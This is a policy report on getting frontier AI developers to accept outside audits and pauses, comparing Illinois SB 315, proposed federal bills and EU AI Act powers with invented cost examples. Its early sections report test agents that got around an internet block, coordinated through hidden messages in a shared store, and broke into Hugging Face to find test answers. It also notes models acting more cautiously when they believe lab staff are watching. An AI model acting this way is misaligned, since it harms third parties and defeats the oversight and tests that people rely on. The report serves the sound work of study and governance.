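# How AI developers can be brought to accept outside safety audits and pauses

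## What audits and pauses ask of a developer, and why it may refuse

A small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Writers on AI policy call them frontier developers, and each law sets its own threshold of computing power or revenue for who counts as one. The company that built a model holds most of the evidence about whether it is dangerous, and also decides whether to keep training. Outsiders therefore ask developers to let other people examine the work and to pause it when there is reason to. Governments, courts, customers, insurers and rival companies can each press for one or the other in some way. How well this works depends on what a developer stands to lose by agreeing.

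Much of what companies and governments did about audits and pauses in late 2026 was a response to an incident at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several of its models, chiefly one it had built for internal research and never planned to release. The models ran as agents, programs that take many steps on a computer without a person directing each one, and OpenAI had tried to block their access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the block, left one another messages in a shared software store, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. In August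 OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published 91 pages. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the two groups to look only at the events of July 7 to 13.

### Evaluations, audits and embedded assessments

A third-party evaluation is a test of a model's capabilities, behavior or safeguards by people outside the company that built it. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, it gave several outside groups early versions to test. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how groups working on cybersecurity and biology tried the model with and without its safety mitigations. Other groups read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out on the way to an answer. The result of an evaluation is a description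 of the model, not a pass or fail grade.

An audit checks whether a developer meets a stated standard, so the developer can fail it. The standard may be a law or the developer's own safety framework, a published document that lists the dangers the developer tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the word more broadly in *Frontier AI Auditing*, to cover checks of a company's safety claims as well as its conduct, and they insist on deep access to non-public information.

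A review of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, came fairly close to an audit. OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain the model to reach the "High" danger level in OpenAI's own framework. The experiments were too large for most outsiders to repeat, so outside reviewers spent several weeks examining OpenAI's methods and results instead. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this kind of work confirmatory assessment. The review was not a full audit, because OpenAI framed the question and decided which recommendations to adopt. Krywko also reported in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that the field had no agreed standard for what a rigorous audit involves.

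In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the company for weeks or months with access to its internal systems. OpenAI signed agreements for several of these in November 2026. One brings in six people from Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behavior in AI models, for four months. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and will publish two reports.

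### Four kinds of pause

A pause is a temporary stop, and it matters a good deal what stops.

In a training pause, the developer stops making the model more capable. In mid-2026, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to deploy. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the Hugging Face breach, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework.

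A pause in internal use takes a model away from the company's own staff. OpenAI did this with a model trained for long-running tasks, after a limited group of employees ran into failures that pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company built new tests and monitoring before it restored limited access. The Hugging Face breach is the reason to take this kind of pause seriously, because a rule that covered only public releases would not have applied to the model that did most of the damage.

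In a release pause, a developer withholds a finished model from the public. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, partly did this in June 2026. It sold Claude Fable 5 to everyone with heavy safeguards, but gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Withdrawal after release is the most disruptive because customers already depend on the product. Three days after that launch, the US government put export controls on both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Fable 5 came back on July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

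### What a developer pays

The staff time an audit takes is hard to reduce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. The people with the answers are usually the researchers a company can least spare. When Anthropic offered the US government expanded early access to its models after the Fable 5 episode, it also offered technical staff and a share of its computing power. Deeper audits require more from the developer. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance, the top two of which they consider not yet feasible. At the higher levels, auditors take less on trust and check more for themselves.

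Delay is nearly the whole burden of a training pause, though it may be minor in an evaluation. OpenAI wrote that its work on security after the breach came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", and Help Net Security put the extra monitoring at an estimated 20% of the computing power used to run the models it covers. Rivals need not stop during a pause. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* shows how the August pause looked to the business press, though a headline doesn't measure how far OpenAI fell behind.

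Audits can also expose a developer's secrets. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that under the November agreements, assessors may see source code, training data and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through training. Developers limit the exposure by contract. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require written approval before a tester publishes anything, and they treat even an unreleased model's output as confidential.

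The harm from a damaging finding is the hardest to estimate. The order against Fable 5 followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic says that it reran the examples and that several older, weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is even roughly right, a modest finding led to a flagship product being off the market for more than two weeks. The harm then depends as much on who reacts to a finding as on how serious it is. Findings can also end up in court. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* describes a suit, brought in November 2026, that centers on a breach OpenAI had itself described in public. A plaintiff could use an auditor's written report just as well.

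### What it may get back

The best-documented gain from an outside audit is early warning. In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Combined with a technique for hijacking the agent, they could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. The testers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, which is some evidence that a quick look would have missed them.

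A developer may also gain market access, trust and legal protection. Fable 5 returned to sale after Anthropic trained a new safeguard and CAISI tested it. Brundage and colleagues argue more generally that passing an audit helps a company win government and corporate customers and gives it evidence of reasonable care if someone later sues. This is plausible, but their paper advocates auditing, several of them work for organizations that carry out such assessments, and their argument relies on experience in other industries. They also concede that when only some developers take part, those developers bear burdens that the others avoid.

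A pause brings in much less. It gives a developer time to fix problems, and OpenAI used that time to strengthen its research systems and test them against attacks, but customers probably won't pay extra for it.

### A simple decision rule

Suppose a developer looks only at its own money. It accepts an audit when

A + q·L ≤ B + p·S

Here A is the direct cost of the audit, including delay, q is the chance that the auditors find something damaging, and L is the loss that such a finding would cause. B is the benefit of accepting the audit, p is the chance that someone punishes a refusal, and S is the size of the sanction.

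In an invented example, an audit costs $5 million and has a 10% chance of a damaging finding, which would cost the developer another $200 million. The expected cost of accepting is $5 million plus 10% of $200 million, or $25 million. If refusing brings a certain fine of $3 million and accepting has no benefit beyond avoiding that fine, the developer saves an expected $22 million by refusing. The table changes one or two of these figures at a time.

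| Case (all figures invented) | A + q·L | B + p·S | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain fine of $3M | $25M | $3M | Refuses |
| Certain fine of $30M | $25M | $30M | Accepts |
| Fine of $30M, with a 50% chance of paying it | $25M | $15M | Refuses |
| Fine of $3M, and a passed audit wins business worth $25M | $25M | $28M | Accepts |
| Fine of $3M, and a confidentiality rule cuts L to $20M | $7M | $3M | Refuses |
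| Fine of $10M, with the same confidentiality rule | $7M | $10M | Accepts |

The confidentiality rule fails by itself because the audit costs $5 million even if it finds nothing, and the fine is only $3 million. The rule does lower the necessary fine from $25 million to $7 million, because a finding does the developer less harm if nobody outside the company can read it. But such a finding is also less useful to the public. Lowering q can have a similar drawback. A developer can lower q by fixing its problems before the auditors arrive, which is what everyone wants, but it can also do so by narrowing what they may look at, which makes the audit easy to accept because it will not find much.

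The same rule applies to a pause, but A matters most because the developer loses revenue and research time. A sanction has to be on the scale of those losses to change the developer's decision.

The rule leaves out other motives. Some managers obey a law because it is the law, whatever the fine. Developers also care about their reputation and their employees, who can object in public or leave. The November agreements are hard to explain without such motives. Thezvi writes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to sign them, while ITPro sees political pressure and points to an accord with the White House that OpenAI says the assessments support. On either account, OpenAI signed without the threat of a fine.

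The largest omission is the harm to others that an audit prevents. Hugging Face suffered the July intrusion, and a developer counts only the part of such damage that comes back to it, for instance through lawsuits or lost customers. A developer that follows the rule will therefore turn down some audits that are well worth the cost for society as a whole.

### Four questions about enforcement

Most of the practical difficulty lies in p, the chance that refusal is punished. Four questions help in assessing any tool: is there a binding duty, can anyone detect a breach, who can act on it, and will the remedy arrive in time?

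Public promises tend not to create an enforceable duty. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but his promise gave them no contract to enforce. Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the November terms gave less access than he had promised; for example, no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

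Detection is hard, even for the developer. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. One of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not know what those messages meant. Detection is harder still for outsiders. The METR and Redwood investigators had six days on site in total, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the volume of material led them to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated well below that of human researchers. The models' own behavior can also complicate testing. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, found that frontier models answered somewhat more cautiously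 when they took the user for an employee of an AI lab, though Krywko reports that the effect was small on average.

Who can act, and how forcefully, varies widely from tool to tool. California's attorney general could subpoena OpenAI and then sue. Apollo has a much weaker power under its published terms. If OpenAI declines to confirm what an employee has told the assessors, Apollo can publicly report that OpenAI declined. The probability of a sanction, p, also depends on the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of enforcement. If outsiders would notice half of all refusals and an authority would punish half of those it heard about (invented figures again), p is 25%, and the sanction has to exceed $100 million to outweigh the $25 million cost of the audit in the example.

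The agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by July 11, and OpenAI began shutting down the test runs on July 19. California's subpoena came in September and its lawsuit in mid-November. A judgment may deter the next developer, but it would come far too late to contain this breach. The export-control order against Fable 5, by contrast, took effect at once. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

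## Laws that require an annual outside audit

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315. Under the act, the largest developers must hire an outside auditor every year. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. California and New York already had safety laws aimed at the same companies, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Both require developers to disclose how they handle severe risks, but neither requires a comparable audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

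### Who needs an audit

The Act applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Only "large" developers need an audit, defined as those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A developer that had raised billions from investors but had little revenue would not need one.

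The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), state registration and whistleblower protection start then, while the safety framework and the audit become mandatory on January 1, 2028. A company that crosses the revenue threshold later has 90 days to hire an auditor. The Act sets no deadline for auditors to finish, so the first reports could arrive well into 2028.

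### What the auditor checks

The auditor checks compliance only with Section 10 of the Act, which mostly concerns the developer's safety framework. A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The auditor therefore has to compare the developer's conduct with its published promises as well as with the statute.

The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model capable of causing a catastrophe, its mitigations, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of using models inside the company. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will, in a single incident, contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with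 a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

Section 10 also contains duties that do not depend on the framework. Before releasing a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of outsiders' role in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its management of these risks. An auditor can check most of this from documents. The Act does not require the auditor to test any models, so a developer could pass the audit in a year when no outsider had evaluated its models, if its framework allowed this.

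The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Illinois Act. The developer may require auditors to read the material on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act does not mention access to staff or computer systems, which may matter a good deal if Chiodo is right that auditors mainly need access to people. An auditor who is denied interviews could still decline to certify the results, and the audit report must describe what information the auditor reviewed.

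The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the field has not yet agreed on any.

The finished report states whether the developer "substantially complied" with Section 10 and explains any material deviation. It assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority, and discloses the auditors' conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general.

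The developer makes the redactions itself. It may remove trade secrets and anything whose release would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it must describe and justify what it removes. If the attorney general asks for the report, the Act guarantees only the redacted version, so reading the rest would presumably require a subpoena. But the developer must keep the full text for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

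### Whether a weak framework can pass

A developer can make its audit easier to pass by promising less in its framework. The Act requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each of the ten topics, but sets no minimum for any of them. Suppose one developer promises to withhold any model that could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, while another promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards" for such a model. If both then release equally capable models of this kind with identical safeguards, the first developer fails its audit and the second passes, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

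Some provisions limit this. A developer must publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, so a company that weakens its promises has to do so publicly. The auditor's assessment of internal controls may also embarrass a company that has put little of its framework into practice. But the auditor's recommendations concern how to comply better, and the Act does not require an opinion on whether the thresholds are set at the right level.

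No audit finding can stop a release. Audits happen yearly, regardless of release dates, and the developer reviews its own risk assessments before deciding whether to deploy a model. If a framework includes a promise to pause, the company can be penalized for breaking it, but the model stays on the market.

One rule in the Act resembles a license. From 2027, it bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois without filing an annual disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement covers ownership and contact details but not safety, and the penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day.

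### What refusal costs

The Act's main penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. They apply to a developer that skips the audit, fails to publish a required document, misleads the public, fails to report a serious incident or breaks its own framework. Only the Illinois attorney general can sue for these penalties, and private citizens have no right to sue under the Act.

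A developer with revenue of $47 billion a year takes in enough to cover a $3 million fine about every 34 minutes. A company at the $500 million threshold would take a little over two days. The hypothetical audit in the previous section had an expected cost of $25 million, so a developer that cared only about money would skip it and pay the fine every year. The attorney general could perhaps count several violations at once, since a missing audit also means a missing public report, but the penalties do not grow with each day of delay.

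Publicity adds to the pressure to comply with the audit requirement. The state must publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, and anyone can then check each company's website for an audit report. If a report is missing, customers and other regulators can see that the company is breaking the law. The Act also leaves duties under other laws intact, so skipping the audit could count against a developer in an ordinary lawsuit.

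Developers therefore seem unlikely to refuse outright. A more realistic worry is that a developer will write a vague framework, hire an undemanding auditor and redact the report heavily, all of which would be hard to punish.

### How a breach comes to light

A yearly audit can miss a lot, so the states also rely on incident reports and employees. In Illinois a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can file reports too. New York's RAISE Act also sets a 72-hour deadline, while California's SB 53 allows 15 days.

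The Illinois law, the first audit law, defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The July breach of Hugging Face, the best-known safety incident of 2026, injured nobody, as far as anyone has reported. OpenAI would therefore have had to report such a breach only if it met a separate test for deception. That test is met only if a model deceives its developer to subvert its controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior. OpenAI's agents did get around a block on internet access, but a lawyer could dispute whether they "deceived" OpenAI and what the hacking test was designed to elicit, so the breach might well have gone unreported.

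Employees can fill part of that gap. Illinois protects staff who work on the risk of such incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities about a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, withholding a report from any director accused in it. An amendment to the state's general whistleblower law extends protection to any employee who reports a violation of the Act in good faith. California's law also protects employees who work on these risks.

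An outside auditor reading documents once a year would probably have learned of the early warning signs at OpenAI much later than the staff who noticed them.

Because the penalties are so small, better detection alone does little to change a company's decision about whether to comply. If whistleblowers raised the chance of a fine for breaking a framework from 10% to 50% (invented figures), the expected fine for a first violation would rise from $100,000 to $500,000. The bigger threat to the company from an employee's report is what may follow outside the Act, such as press coverage or a lawsuit under another law.

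### Federal proposals

A draft bill in Congress would require stronger audits than Illinois does. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the discussion draft, called the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would direct CAISI, the government's AI testing body, to certify independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI developers. Any frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that verification would take place twice a year, CAISI would receive the results, and penalties could reach $1 million a day.

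In July the same two lawmakers introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) identifies as H.R. 9925. The July text would require large developers to have an annual outside compliance audit, in wording that often matches the Illinois Act. The very largest developers would also need continuing assessment by an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department.

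| | Illinois Act | FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Revenue above $500M in the last calendar year | Revenue above $50M and at least $1B of AI spending over three years | Revenue above $5B and at least $10B of AI spending over three years |
| What the outsider decides | Whether the developer complied with Section 10, including its own framework | Whether the developer complied with its own framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |
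| How often | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Access | Materials | Materials, records, staff and systems | Materials, records, staff and systems |
| Does government get the full report? | Not guaranteed | Yes | Yes |
| Highest penalty for refusing | $1M, then $3M | $1M a day | $1M a day |

The IVO assessment addresses weak frameworks. An IVO would judge whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is much harder to judge than whether a company kept its commitments, because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a catastrophe from a new model, and a developer can always argue that the benefits are enormous. The Commerce Department would also have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, which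 may do more than the IVO assessment to rule out the vaguest ones.

An IVO would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hold back bad news. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO what it was doing about the recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps were adequate. The bill does not itself require the developer to follow the recommendations, but the department would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

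An audit finding could also lead to a pause. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the developer to suspend training, release or internal use of the model. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, followed by a final order for 90 days, which the Secretary could renew if the danger persisted. Violating an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

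These orders would become the only way federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the government had justified its export-control order against Fable 5 on that ground, Anthropic could have asked a court to strike the order down.

The daily penalties change the decision rule considerably. At the maximum rate, 25 days of refusal would cost as much as the $25 million audit in the invented example. The U.S. Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted in, could also ask a court for an injunction requiring the audit. The Illinois penalty section does not mention injunctions.

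The bill would also widen incident reporting. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, it shortens the reporting deadline from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours, and three of its four kinds of reportable incident require no harm. Loss of control over a model would be enough, so a breach like the one at Hugging Face would be much more likely to qualify.

However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes whistleblower protections in the June draft, and the July bill has none.

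OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls the lawmakers' proposals "a productive step forward" and says many of their provisions deserve support. OpenAI's own plan, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* analyzes, would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override the states. OpenAI, which Illinois will soon require to undergo outside audits, is thus willing to accept that duty if it comes from federal law and replaces the state versions.

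### How federal law could remove the state audits

Congress can preempt, or override, state law. Under Section 9 of the July FRONTIER Act, no state could adopt or enforce a law that places "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas of catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. Those areas include the audit that Illinois requires. A state could argue that duties already in force are not "new", but the section bans enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that it covers existing duties too. Whistleblower protection is not on the list, so state rules on it would probably remain in force.

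The bill could leave a gap between state and federal requirements. Preemption would apply as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have a year to arrange their first federal audit, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. If Congress had passed the July text in mid-2027, preemption would have canceled the Illinois audit before it started, and the federal audit might not have begun until mid-2028. IVO assessments would come even later, a year after the department licensed the first IVO able to take a client.

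Illinois has a gentler way to avoid duplication. Its emergency management agency can designate a federal law as equivalent if that law requires comparable outside audits. A developer can then choose to follow the federal law instead. If it then breaks that law, it also violates the Illinois Act, so the state attorney general can still enforce the rules.

The industry's main argument for federal preemption of state AI laws is the cost of complying with many different laws. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told a December panel that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most and could drive some services out of certain states, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband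 Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions and that most of the amount is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

This objection is fairly weak against audit laws in particular. Illinois doesn't require an audit of businesses with less than $500 million in revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws so similar that they already amount to a national standard in practice. Schruers's example of conflicting rules came from online age verification, where the conflict is easier to see. His argument would be stronger if ten more states each required a separate audit with its own report, because Illinois's equivalence rule covers only federal law.

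Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied on the same panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but he objected to a freeze on state laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. The June draft would have limited preemption to three years. The July bill has no time limit, so its preemption would last until Congress changed the law.

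The Trump administration has meanwhile put pressure on state AI laws without waiting for Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funds. EPIC argues that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state law. That may well be right, but the administration's pressure can work without a court victory. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one while suits from xAI and the Justice Department were still pending. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia's frontier AI bill in Utah died in the state Senate after a White House letter called it "unfixable".

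By December 2026 Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act, and its sponsors were rewriting it. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Although Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think the states may still move faster than Congress (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs in 2027.

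If the federal law set only a floor, someone would have to decide whether the Illinois law is more protective. The Illinois audit covers more duties, including the ban on misleading statements, but the July federal text gives auditors access to staff and backs the audit with far larger penalties. A court's answer could depend on whether it compared the two laws as a whole or clause by clause.

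## Regulators that can test a model, restrict it or withhold approval

The European Union has gone further than any US state. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand access to an advanced AI model, test it, and ask the developer to take it off the European market. The AI Act of 2024 created these powers, and the Commission's AI Office uses them. They apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

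The Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, and it has no revenue threshold. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

### How a case would run

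The AI Office normally starts with technical dialogues with a developer and uses its formal powers only if these are not enough, according to the Commission's explainer, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

The mildest of these powers, in *Article 91*, lets the Commission request the developer's documentation and anything else it needs to judge compliance. The request is binding without a further decision, and the developer must answer by its deadline. The Commission can fine a developer that stays silent or gives a misleading answer. Judging by Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it would probably send a second request before fining a developer for silence.

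If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* lets the AI Office test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel of outside experts. It has to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but does not need the Board's consent.

The developer must provide access to its model once the Commission adopts a decision that lists the access it wants and sets a deadline. Under the Commission's procedural rules of July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, this can include the source code, the model weights, the servers that run the model, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The developer may not hamper the tests with technical limits, and the Commission can make it switch off any logging that would show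 what the evaluators are doing. But the rules give evaluators no right to interview the developer's staff.

The Commission, not the developer, chooses the experts. It must consider their ties to the developer, including any contracts over at least the previous 12 months, and the developer may object to an expert it thinks is not independent. Independent experts may be hard to find. Christoph (2026) points out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that very few evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and that several of the best-known groups have worked with the companies the Commission would want them to test. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, so the Commission has some discretion.

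Under *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an Article 92 evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Oddly, the text does not require an evaluation before this harsher measure, only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", though a court would probably expect strong evidence.

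A request under Article 93 takes a model off the market only if the developer complies, though the Commission can fine a developer that ignores the request. If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding by a decision that ends the matter.

Before fining a developer under Article 101, the Commission must open proceedings, send the developer its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply, and decide whether the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The process can take years. Christoph considers the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the closest precedent. Under that law, the Commission opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025.

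In an emergency, the July rules let the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage, and the Commission must make an initial finding that the developer has broken the Act. This power is the closest thing in the EU's rules to an immediate release pause, but its legal basis may be weak. The AI Act authorized the Commission to write "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fining companies, and a developer could argue that blocking a product goes well beyond that. Article 101 also doesn't list disobeying an interim order among the grounds for a fine, so the Commission might have to fine the company for the original breach instead.

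| Step | When the developer has to comply | What refusal can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | By the deadline in the request | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15M |
| Access to the model (Article 92) | By the deadline in a Commission decision | The same fine |
| Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | On request, but only a fine enforces it | The same fine |
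| Developer's own commitments (Article 93) | Once a decision makes them binding | The Commission can reopen the case |
| Interim measures (July 2026 rules) | When the decision takes effect | Unclear |

None of these provisions mentions a pause in training. A request to reduce a risk could perhaps include a pause, but the explicit powers concern what a company offers on the European market.

### What a fine costs compared with losing the market

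The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. For larger companies, the maximum is about 11 days of revenue.

The EU could fine a developer with annual revenue of $47 billion at most about $1.4 billion, 470 times the largest penalty for a single violation in Illinois. If an EU evaluation had an expected cost of $25 million, like the audit in the first section's invented example, this developer would save money by accepting it even if refusal carried only a 2% chance of the full fine.

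However, the maximum fine is the same for refusing access as for breaking the Act's safety rules. A developer that knows its model would fail badly may prefer to refuse access and pay the fine, which keeps evidence of the worse violation inside the company.

Losing the European market would cost the developer far more than a fine. If the EU provided a fifth of its revenue (an invented share), a year off the market would cost about $9.4 billion, and the loss would exceed the maximum fine after 55 days. Customers who had moved to a rival might not come back.

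The Commission can enforce a request to withdraw a model only by fining the developer. On these figures, a developer facing a long withdrawal would do better to keep selling and pay the fine. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments but sets no daily rate, so the Commission would probably have to bring a second case to increase the pressure. I doubt a company with large European business customers would defy the Commission so openly, but a regulator shouldn't have to rely on that reluctance.

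A developer could also leave the EU by choice, or never launch a model there. This protects Europeans from some risks, such as bad advice from a chatbot, but not from others, such as a hacker using a model sold only in the United States to attack a hospital in Lyon.

### The duty to bring in outside evaluators

In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But Article 55 of the Act requires developers to evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, without specifying who must do it. The Act's preamble, which courts use to interpret the rules, mentions "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate.

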